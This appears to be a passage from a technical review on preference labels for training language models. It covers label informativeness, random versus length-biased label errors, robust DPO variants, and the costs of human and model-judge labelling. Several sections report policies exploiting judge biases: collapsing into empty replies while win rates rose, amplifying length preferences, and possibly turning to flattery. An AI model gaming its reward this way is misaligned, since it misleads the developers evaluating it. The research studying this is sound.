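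But $v$ is often larger for clear pairs. Suppose outputs differ in only one feature, and the reward model has to learn how much weight to give it. Then $v$ grows in proportion to the gap, and a label is most informative at a gap of about 2.4, where labellers are right 92 percent of the time. Compared with that maximum, a label provides 2 percent as much information at a gap of 0.2, 45 percent at a gap of 1, and about 20 percent at a gap of 6. This agrees with the finding that DPO works best on pairs that are well separated but not extreme.

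Close pairs are more valuable when the outputs differ in several features that offset each other. For example, a friendly answer that gives a slightly wrong cooking time for an egg may be close in overall quality to a curt answer that gives the right time. A label on this pair helps show how much accuracy matters compared with tone. A clear pair, in which one answer is both friendlier and more accurate, can't show this. A developer who discards every close pair therefore loses most of the evidence about trade-offs.

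### Pairs ordered by an outside check

An outside check can supply reliable labels even when two outputs look almost the same. When two programs differ by one character, a reader may struggle to choose between them, but running them can show that only one works. MIA-DPO similarly used the known answer to each question as the chosen output.

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled eight programs for each problem and ran the problem's tests on them. They kept at most one program that passed and one that failed. If a model solves a problem 90 percent of the time, two samples will include both a pass and a failure 18 percent of the time, while eight samples will do so 57 percent of the time. Sampling more outputs therefore yields useful pairs from more of the problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always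 fails.

Their main method trains on a separate label for each program and each function within it, rather than on pairs. They compared test results and a model judge as sources of the function labels. The judge marked too many working functions as faulty, and training on its labels produced worse models.

Tests can also be wrong or incomplete. Among 6,573 training programs from one model, the researchers counted 1,428 conflicts in which a program passed the original tests but one of its functions failed a separate test written by another model. The original tests may have missed a bug, or the function's test may have been too strict.

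Reliable labels also don't guarantee a large improvement. The DPO baseline raised Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 68.9 to 69.5 percent, or one more problem solved. A test measures only what it covers, so two programs can both pass even if one is far easier to read. Most chat prompts have no such test.

### Whether active selection earns its cost

The methods so far have mostly been compared with one another or with a single baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether choosing pairs deliberately works better than choosing them at random when both approaches get the same number of labels. Its active method first chooses the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, measured by how improbable the policy's own outputs are. It then chooses the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the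 policy.

They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using DPO on fresh outputs throughout training. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three sizes of GPT-5, and the same judge that labelled the pairs also compared the trained policy with its starting point. These are the average win rates with GPT-5 judges, over three runs each:

| Policy and prompts | Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
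|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random selection did better than the active method in all six comparisons. It had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of judge, model and prompt type. Each round of selection and training also took 181 seconds with the active method, compared with 9 seconds with random selection. The extra computation would matter less if people supplied the labels, but it would still be justified only if it improved the results.

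Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's outputs are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well. The active method's selection rule may also explain the result, because a label changes little when the policy already gives one output a much higher implied reward and the judge agrees. The study tested only this method, so opposed prompts or a strong outside scorer might still work better than random pairs. The result also may not hold for much larger models.

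Active selection seemed to help in some unstable runs. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, while active selection left it unchanged. The results of random selection varied widely between runs. In one collapsed run with this model and judge, the policy ended up returning empty replies to all 16 sample prompts while its win rate rose above 70 percent.

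The researchers suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models. But on general instructions with the weakest judge, active selection lowered Llama-3.2-3B's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.4 points, while random selection raised it by 1.1. With another judge, Qwen3-1.7B lost more than 9 points under both methods.

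## How label errors affect the trained model

A large set of cheap labels helps only if training can average out their errors. A model judge can label far more pairs than people can, but its errors tend to recur on the same kinds of output, while human raters' errors are more often slips and guesses. Many labels from a biased judge may train a better or worse model than fewer, noisier human labels, depending on how each kind of error affects the reward model or the policy.

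### Random flips

Suppose people prefer output A to output B with probability $p$, and each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the outputs contain. The dataset records A as the winner when a label for A stays as it was or a label for B flips:

$$P(\text{label A})=(1-e)p+e(1-p)=e+(1-2e)p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P(\text{label A})-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

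If $e$ is below 50 percent, the output that people prefer still gets most of the labels. At a gap of 1, its share falls from 73 to 62 percent when a quarter of the labels flip.

Each label does carry less information. A change in the quality gap now moves the probability of the label by only $1-2e$ times as much, and information depends on the square of that movement. For a close pair, a label is therefore worth $(1-2e)^2$ of a clean one:

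| Labels flipped | Value of a label on a close pair | Labels needed to replace one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |

Flipped labels do more damage when one output is clearly better, where a clean label is almost certain to be right. At a gap of 3, a single clean label picks the better output 95 percent of the time. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, matching that accuracy takes a majority vote of eleven labels, and measuring the size of the gap takes about 18 times as many labels as it would with clean ones.

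Flipped labels also shrink the gaps between rewards. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a reward model that fits the average label perfectly would estimate a reward gap of 1 as 0.47, a gap of 3 as 0.98, and no gap as more than 1.10. It would still rank the outputs correctly, but smaller gaps change the policy less. In the formula for the best policy, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, the penalty for drift.

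A large network may also memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning the average. DPO is vulnerable to this because it makes its largest updates where the policy contradicts the label. Once a policy has learned to prefer the six-minute egg answer to the twelve-minute one, a flipped label on that pair changes the policy more than a correct label would.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

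Suppose an answer's quality depends only on whether it gives the right cooking time, which adds 1 to its reward. A judge also adds 1 for the right time, but it adds another 0.5 if the answer is long. It therefore chooses a long answer over an equally good short one 62 percent of the time.

A reward model trained on this judge's labels learns a weight of 0.5 on length, when the weight should be 0. With a hundred labels the estimate might be 0.3 or 0.8, and with a million it will be very close to 0.5, so collecting more labels does not remove the error.

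Training the policy then magnifies the error. Suppose the initial policy writes long and short answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy under these rewards multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or 148, so it writes long answers more than 99 percent of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data.

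Human labels can have the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, for example one that shifts their preference for a kind of answer from 50 to 53 percent. That shift corresponds to a weight of only 0.12, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would raise the favored kind of answer from 50 to 77 percent of all outputs. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites evidence that human raters systematically reward flattery.

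The same example gives a rough estimate of how many noisy human labels it takes to match a biased judge. Suppose unbiased raters label pairs that are equal in quality but differ in length, and a quarter of their labels flip. After correcting for the flips, the standard error of the estimated weight on length is $4/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labels. With 64 labels it is 0.5, the same as the error from the judge's labels, which doesn't shrink as more are collected. If the judge's bias were 0.12 instead, matching it would take about 1,100 human labels.

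A real reward model has to learn thousands of distinctions, so it needs many more labels than the example uses. The example also assumes that the raters have no bias. If they favored length as much as the judge does, their labels would be no better than the judge's in that respect, and the judge's larger number of labels would be worth having.

A model can learn a shortcut even when every label is correct. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies pairs in which one model writes every chosen output and another writes every rejected one. For pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, length alone was enough to distinguish the chosen outputs from the rejected ones. One pair of Olmo 2 models differed little in length but still trained a poor model, so the researchers looked at formatting, such as bold type, as another possible shortcut. In such cases the developer needs to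 change the pairs, because the labels are already correct.

### Experiments with random errors

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how wrong labels affect a policy's outputs. The researchers trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to set the correct label for each random pair of outputs. They then made between 5 and 50 percent of the labels wrong, trained with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare the policy's outputs with those of the starting model.

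When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The arithmetic above predicts this kind of acceleration, since a label loses less than half its value when the share of wrong labels rises from 10 to 20 percent, but three-quarters when it rises from 40 to 45 percent. Training still improved the model when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, with a win rate above 50 percent, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

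Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label noise: random flips, mistakes that were more common on close pairs, and random errors added to each output's reward. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. The researchers concluded that the rate of noise matters and the type doesn't, which is too broad because none of the three biased the labels toward a particular feature of the text.

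Newer experiments with random flips show the same general pattern. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The win rate for DPO on flipped labels was 45.9 percent with a tenth of the labels flipped, 41.7 percent with a fifth and 34.5 percent with three-tenths.

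The calculation for close pairs implies that 19,852 labels, with 30 percent of them flipped, carry about as much information as 3,200 clean ones. Training on 3,200 clean pairs would therefore show how much of the loss comes from missing information and how much from memorising wrong labels.

In *PORT* (2026), which used Anthropic's data, the safety rate of a DPO policy fell from 45 to 38 percent as label noise rose from 20 to 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues repeated their scaling experiments with Bradley-Terry labels, 33.6 percent of which differed from the noiseless labels. Performance followed the same trend, though less tightly, and they suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

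Reward models seem to tolerate moderate noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench, a set of pairs with agreed answers. The model scored 80.4 percent with a quarter of its training labels randomised, 75.7 percent with half and 53.2 percent with all of them. Some random labels are correct by chance, so randomising half the labels flips closer to 25 percent of them than 50.

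The same study found that a systematic shift in the labels did almost no harm. But that shift moved the rating scale without making any feature of the text look better, so the result doesn't show that a judge's bias toward longer outputs is harmless.

### Experiments with errors that follow length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips chosen by length, at the same rates. The length-dependent flips made shorter outputs look better. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data and measured how often the trained policy's implied rewards ranked test pairs correctly:

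| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

With DPO, flipping 10 percent of the labels based on length did more damage than flipping 40 percent at random. This is the most direct evidence that systematic errors are worse than random ones at the same rate. The exact figures deserve some caution because accuracy rose when the share of length-based flips increased from 10 to 20 percent, which suggests that results vary between runs. The test also measures how the policy ranks pairs, not the quality of its outputs.

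Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels. It helped at every rate of random label flips, but when the flips depended on response length, it did worse than ordinary DPO at rates of 20 percent and above and ranked more than half the test pairs wrongly. A likely explanation is that giving less weight to unusual labels helps only when the errors look unusual. When a simple rule such as "shorter is better" explains many of the labels, correct labels that break the rule can look like mistakes.

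*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) measured output quality as well as ranking accuracy. It made the chance of a label being flipped depend on features of the pair, including length. The quality of outputs from models trained with DPO and a related method, SimPO, fell rapidly as flips increased. Ranking accuracy fell more sharply on the dataset whose chosen and rejected outputs differed more, as expected from the arithmetic for clear pairs.

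Reward models also learn errors from real preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Preference models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4 percent of comparisons involving these rewrites. The study traced the biases to the models' training data.

### Training on human labels and on model labels

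Lee and colleagues had people judge the policies they trained on human and model labels. PaLM 2's largest version supplied the model labels, and its smallest version was the policy:

| Result | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
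| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The policies trained on human labels and on model labels did not differ significantly on summaries or helpful replies, and they were also about equal when compared directly. On harmlessness, the policy trained on model labels did significantly better, and the starting model scored only 64 percent. For summaries, adding model labels to the human ones gave no improvement over human labels alone.

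Training on either kind of label made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to more than 160, and adjusting for length lowered both win rates by about 12 points. Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the policy trained on model labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

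Reward models trained on human labels predicted new human labels more accurately than reward models trained on model labels did. Accuracy was 79.3 percent compared with 74.2 percent on summaries, and 76.0 percent compared with 67.8 percent on helpful replies. The policies trained with the two kinds of reward model were nonetheless equally good. Part of the higher accuracy may come from learning the raters' habits, which helps a reward model predict their labels but doesn't help a policy write better replies.

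Using a much weaker judge did surprisingly little harm. When the smallest version of PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, it agreed with people 15 percentage points less often than the largest version did, but people still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68 percent of the time. This is possibly because many of the judge's errors came from the order in which it saw the two summaries. Lee and colleagues averaged its choices over both orders, which turns such an error into a soft label near 0.5. That label provides little training signal but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction.

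These experiments don't show whether more pairs can make up for biased labels, because both policies learned from the same number of pairs. The experiments also used a judge from 2023.

A more recent comparison shows that a better source of preferred outputs doesn't guarantee a better policy. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained two speech models with DPO. The rejected output was always the model's own speech. The preferred one was "expert" speech, meaning either a recording of a real person or the output of a stronger speech model, Qwen3-TTS. Nobody rated the pairs. The table gives the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong:

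| Preferred speech | CosyVoice | GPT-SoVITS |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.87% | 9.50% |
| Recordings of people | 4.59% | 18.12% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.27% | 7.54% |

The human recordings were easier to understand than CosyVoice's own speech, but training on them made both models worse. Training first converts the recordings into the model's own sound tokens, which for CosyVoice removed most of their advantage. Qwen3-TTS's speech kept its advantage.

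The training method mattered too. Two alternatives to DPO that treat the chosen and rejected outputs separately slightly improved CosyVoice with the same human recordings. When Vu and colleagues reduced DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, the error rate rose to 29.78 percent. All these figures are single estimates, so the small differences mean little. The study is only indirect evidence about raters and judges, because it concerns who produced the preferred output, not who chose between two outputs.

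### Tests with known answers

A model judge's rate of agreement with human raters isn't enough to tell whose mistakes cause the disagreements. Suppose a rater is right on 75 percent of pairs, and the judge gives the same label as the rater on 70 percent. If their errors are independent, the judge is right on 90 percent of pairs, more than the rater. If the judge repeats every mistake the rater makes, it is right on only 45 percent, and if they never make the same mistake, it is right on 95 percent.

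A test with known answers can distinguish a judge's mistakes from mere disagreements with raters. JudgeBench, for example, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of its questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where correctness doesn't depend on taste. Developers could give raters the same pairs to see whether they make the same mistakes as the judge. If they do, human labels won't correct those mistakes.

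A high score on such a test doesn't prove that the judge chose for the right reasons. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a newer test for reward models, for simple features that predict the preferred response. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest features had nothing to do with wording, and length and formatting were signs of a rejected response. In the safety part, apologetic refusals were always on the preferred side. A judge that simply favored shorter answers or apologies could therefore gain points without assessing the content.

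*One Bias After Another* (2026) separates length from correctness by changing the length of answers to grade-school mathematics problems without changing whether they are correct. In one version, the correct answers average 477 words. If a reward model prefers a wrong answer because the correct one is shorter or longer, it has a measurable length bias that can't be justified as a matter of human taste.

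Questions with known answers are mostly ones that developers could check automatically anyway. A judge that can recognise a correct proof may still be bad at picking the warmer of two birthday messages.

### Judges related to the model they train

A judge's bias can also be hard to detect when the same judge evaluates the trained policy. Suppose a policy trained on labels from the judge with a bias of 0.5 toward length has learned to write long answers almost every time, with no gain in accuracy. When that judge compares this policy with the original, which writes long answers half the time, it prefers the trained policy in 56 percent of comparisons, although a reader who cares only about accuracy would see no improvement.

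Researchers use the term preference leakage for results that are inflated because the judge evaluating a model is related to the one that supplied the model's training data. The two judges may be the same model, one may have learned from the other's outputs, or both may belong to the same family. In the last two cases, a developer who switches to a judge with a different name could still get results with much the same bias.

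The run in which Oh and colleagues' policy collapsed into returning empty replies is an extreme example, because the same reward model labelled the pairs and measured the win rate. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge the final outputs. Using a judge model unrelated to the labeller costs less, but that judge can have the same bias.

### Repeated self-judging

A policy can improve by judging itself, at least once. Lee and colleagues trained the smallest PaLM 2 model to write helpful replies, using the model's scores for its own outputs as rewards. The policy and judge began as the same model, yet people preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66 percent of the time. A model may therefore be more reliable at judging replies than at writing them.

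Repeating the process can magnify a very small bias. Suppose the judge adds 0.05 to the reward for a long answer, so it chooses the longer of two equally good answers only 51.2 percent of the time. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, then after $k$ rounds the best policy is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and half the answers long at the start, 62 percent are long after one round, 92 percent after five and 99 percent after ten. The judge's bias stays the same throughout. If the judge is updated along with the policy and comes to favor its own habits, the change could be faster.

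If the random errors in each round are independent, their combined effect after ten rounds is only about three times as large as after one, while the effect of real differences in quality is ten times as large. Repeated rounds can therefore reduce the influence of random errors relative to quality, but not that of a constant bias. Keeping the original model as the reference in every round would prevent the buildup in this example, but would limit how far the policy can improve.

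### Remedies for random errors

If a developer knows the flip rate, robust DPO can correct the loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss with the label as recorded and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Suppose the policy's implied reward is 1 point higher for the better output, and a quarter of the labels are flipped. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. The robust losses are −0.19 and 1.81. Their average over three correct labels and one flipped label is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label. The correction removes the distortion on average but can't restore the information lost through the flipped labels.

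Luo and colleagues compared this loss with several others. Each figure is a win rate against DPO trained on the original labels:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DPO with smoothed labels | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
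| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered part of the lost performance, and label smoothing reduced performance further, although both methods used the true flip rate. The two methods that adjust each pair separately showed no decline. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each label is to be correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses according to those probabilities. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, keeps full weight on labels that match the policy's ranking of the pair and reduces the weight of labels that strongly contradict it.

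The reason these two methods work is less clear. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30 percent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet its policy did equally well. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. UltraFeedback may already contain many wrong labels, or the methods may improve training for a reason unrelated to finding errors.

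Even if it knew the true quality of both outputs, any method for detecting flipped labels would misclassify at least 27 percent of labels when half are flipped and the quality gap is 1, because people often prefer the worse of two close outputs anyway.

Gao and colleagues tested simpler remedies. Increasing $\beta$ or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't help in general and sometimes lowered the win rate. Removing pairs with a small estimated gap did help, even when this discarded more than half of the data. It didn't help when the label flips were unrelated to the gap. But their filter estimated the gap with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and a developer would have to use a less reliable scorer.

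### Remedies for systematic errors

Corrections that assume one flip rate for every pair can't undo a bias in the labels. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues tied the label flips to a feature unrelated to true quality and measured the angle between the learned preferences and the true ones. The angle was about 34 degrees with both DPO and robust DPO, 32 with RW-DPO and 9 with correct labels. Robust DPO brought the overall size of the rewards closer to the truth but left the angle about the same.

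Modeling the bias itself is more promising. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO, which estimates each label's chance of being wrong from features such as length. The trained policy's output quality held up as label flips that depended on such features increased. But the developer has to include the right features, and the experiments tested the method on a kind of error it was designed to model.

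*Learning Where It Matters* proposes GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is easily reversed by a small change to the policy. With 10 percent of the labels flipped based on response length, GAPO ranked 63.3 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 51.7 percent for DPO. With 40 percent flipped, both ranked 52.0 percent correctly. The researchers tested GAPO's outputs only under random flips. With 20 percent of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, a policy trained with GAPO had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 27.8, compared with 27.4 for Dr. DPO.

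Correcting for length directly can remove useful information, because some longer answers are better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that made rewards depend less on length but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. It also argues that when a reward model relies on several misleading features, suppressing one redirects the policy toward the others. A policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more might use more headings or flatter the user instead.

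*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds counterexamples to the training data, in which the padded or flattering version is the rejected output. These pairs contradict the bias, and the developer knows the right label because the padding adds nothing. Each bias needs its own set of counterexamples, so the method only covers biases that someone has thought to look for.

Most of the remedies for model judges described earlier, such as reversing the order or adding a rubric, have been shown only to change how often the judge agrees with people. Lee and colleagues tested whether higher agreement leads to a better policy. They trained two summarisation policies on labels from different prompts. One set of labels agreed with people 78.0 percent of the time and the other 76.1 percent. People significantly preferred the policy trained on the labels with higher agreement. But its reward model was less accurate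 at predicting human choices, at 74.2 percent compared with 77.9, so a developer who chose the reward model by accuracy would have ended up with the worse policy.

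## What a usable label costs and how people and models can share the work

A person's comparison of two outputs usually costs between ten cents and a few dollars. A model judge's comparison costs a few cents at most, and sometimes far less than one cent. Price alone isn't enough to choose between them, because some labels are unusable and others repeat the same mistake. Several recent methods therefore use a model for most of the labels and people for the rest.

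### Prices

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human rater and $0.06 with GPT-4. The human figure is still plausible, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair for a large dataset used to train reward models.

Experts cost much more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to evaluate legal work, the data company Snorkel AI typically paid its annotators $100 to $150 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute comparison costs $17 to $25. Other annotators came from law firms and worked pro bono, so a study's spending can understate what the same labels would cost someone else.

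Prices for model judges have fallen sharply. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, estimate that 1,000 comparisons cost $75 with Claude Opus, $50 with a late-2023 version of GPT-4, $1.20 with GPT-4o mini, and $0.21 to $0.48 with the open models they tuned.

Two annotation studies from 2026 show in more detail what such prices include. Neither labels preference pairs, so the amounts don't carry over directly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. This cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or $0.083 each. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, or $0.001 each.

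A quarter of the $416 was the recruitment platform's fee. The rest paid workers to label short texts, with a median length of 14 words. In the main round, each worker labelled about 1,100 comments in three hours, or about one every ten seconds. At the same pay and fee rates, a comparison that takes a minute would cost about $0.27.

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or a reference to one specific person. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English cost $40.98 per 100 answers. Hartmann had to discard the work of 23 of the 41, mostly because of inattention, but still had to pay them, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable answers. Local students were cheaper at $68.75 per 100, even though the crowdworkers' initial price was lower.

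### What the prices leave out

Human labels need preparation, including the screening tests and feedback described earlier. Hakimi and colleagues first piloted a single question about hostility, and agreement was very low (kappa 0.175). They then asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Agreement in later rounds was between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale.

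The $0.083 and $0.001 figures exclude this design work. GPT-5.2 benefited from it too, because its prompt reused the human guidelines word for word. Classifiers trained on its labels beat those trained on human labels only when it answered the same two questions. Without the pilot with people, a developer might have had cheap labels that were not worth using.

The price of a model judge's label depends on how much text the judge reads and writes. Suppose the instructions, the prompt and two outputs come to 1,300 tokens, and the judge answers with one token. If a written token costs five times as much as a token read, adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning makes the comparison nearly five times as expensive. Having the judge compare the outputs in both orders doubles that, to nearly ten times the price of the original one-token comparison. If each output grows from 400 to 2,000 tokens, the judge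 reads another 3,200 tokens in each order.

A model that reasons before answering can also fail to produce a label. Hakimi and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.5 with a limit of 16,384 output tokens per comment, and the model reached that limit on 136 comments before giving a valid answer.

Longer outputs also make human labels more expensive. Reading two 600-word answers at 240 words a minute takes about five minutes, which costs $1.25 at $15 an hour. Checking facts adds to that cost.

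Attention signals carry no fee per label, but the developer needs access to the model's internals and has to run the model on its own or rented machines. The fastest software for running language models avoids storing attention weights, so extracting them can also slow the model down. Constructing pairs takes computation even when the labels are free. For example, pairing the best and worst of eight outputs requires generating and scoring all eight.

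Hartmann adds that AI companies sell their services at a considerable loss, so the price of using a commercial model is below its true cost. A budget based on current prices could be too low if companies raise them.

### Price per unit of information

Dividing the price per label by the share of correct labels can be misleading, because nobody can pick out the correct labels without already knowing them. By this measure, Hartmann's crowdworkers were cheaper than the students, at $59.82 per 100 correct answers compared with $85.13. Labelling preference pairs by coin toss, at a cent per toss, would cost only two cents per correct label, but the dataset would be worthless.

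A better measure uses the value of a label when a share $e$ of labels flip at random:

$$\text{price of one clean label's worth}=\frac{\text{price per label}}{(1-2e)^2}$$

Lee and colleagues' prices apply to summaries. On these, a single rater matched the researchers 72 percent of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' study, and PaLM 2 matched human raters 63 to 78 percent of the time, depending on its size. If GPT-4 were somewhere in that range, and each mismatch were a flipped label, the comparison would look like this:

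| Labeller | Price per label | Share flipped | Price of one clean label's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | $0.67 | 28% | $3.46 |
| Model judge, higher accuracy | $0.06 | 22% | $0.19 |
| Model judge, lower accuracy | $0.06 | 37% | $0.89 |

The judge's accuracy was measured on pairs where the human raters were confident, so the comparison in the table is biased in the judge's favor. Its advantage is still large. At six cents a label, a judge would need to be right only 57 percent of the time to match the human rater's value for money.

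At $0.48 per 1,000 labels, it would need to be right only 50.6 percent of the time. The developer would then need about 7,200 of its labels to replace one clean label, and the formula leaves out the cost of generating and training on that many pairs.

It also assumes that errors average out, but systematic errors don't. In the earlier example, 64 noisy human labels were as accurate about length as any number of labels from a judge with a bias of 0.5. At $0.67 each, they cost $43. Matching a judge with a bias of 0.12 would take 1,100 human labels and cost roughly $740. A developer comparing the two sources therefore needs to know the direction of their errors as well as their price and agreement rate.

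### Tuning a judge for cost

Salinas and colleagues looked for the best judge at each price by testing 4,480 combinations of model, prompt, temperature and order of outputs. They ran every combination on 400 human-labelled comparisons, then the best 1,200 combinations on 1,200 comparisons, and finally the best 400 combinations on 3,548 comparisons. The search cost about $2,000. They estimate that the usual test, in which each judge ranks many chatbots, would have cost about $2 million.

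They then tested the chosen judges on 3,000 new comparisons. People could declare a tie, so random guessing would agree with them a third of the time:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Price per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 42% | none |
| Tuned, under 10 billion parameters | 45% | $0.21 |
| Tuned, under 32 billion | 47% | $0.48 |
| Tuned, under 72 billion | 49% | $0.48 |
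| GPT-4o mini with a standard prompt | 50% | $1.20 |

The large tuned judge nearly matched GPT-4o mini for less than half the price. But a developer would have to label almost 3 million pairs before the savings covered a $2,000 search for settings, so reusing the published ones makes more sense. The best judge was only 8 points better than a rule that costs nothing.

Asking the judge to explain its choice, or to answer the prompt itself first, cost more and reduced agreement with people. Averaging over both orders of the outputs increased agreement, so the second run was worth the extra cost. The answer format mattered almost as much as the choice of model, and the best format was a score out of 10 for each output.

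The search optimized only agreement and price. Judges that agreed more with people also changed their verdict less often when the order of the outputs changed, but Salinas and colleagues warn that tuning might strengthen judges' bias toward length or style. If the human labels favor long answers, a search for agreement will favor judges that do the same.

### Spreading human labels through a model judge

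Liu and colleagues used human labels to guide model judges. They started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and tried to identify which existing labels to trust.

People checked a small set of pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from model judges and tested it on the human-checked pairs. Where it did badly, they searched for similar pairs that nobody had checked yet. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the human label, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

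$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the reward model got wrong therefore led to eight new ones, a pair it got right with a probability of 0.6 led to four, and one with a probability of 0.9 led to one. Several model judges then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

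People did no further labelling for the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The researchers compared the reward model's predictions with the existing labels and sent the pairs where the two differed to the model judges. They also filtered the pairs with another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs that remained beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks.

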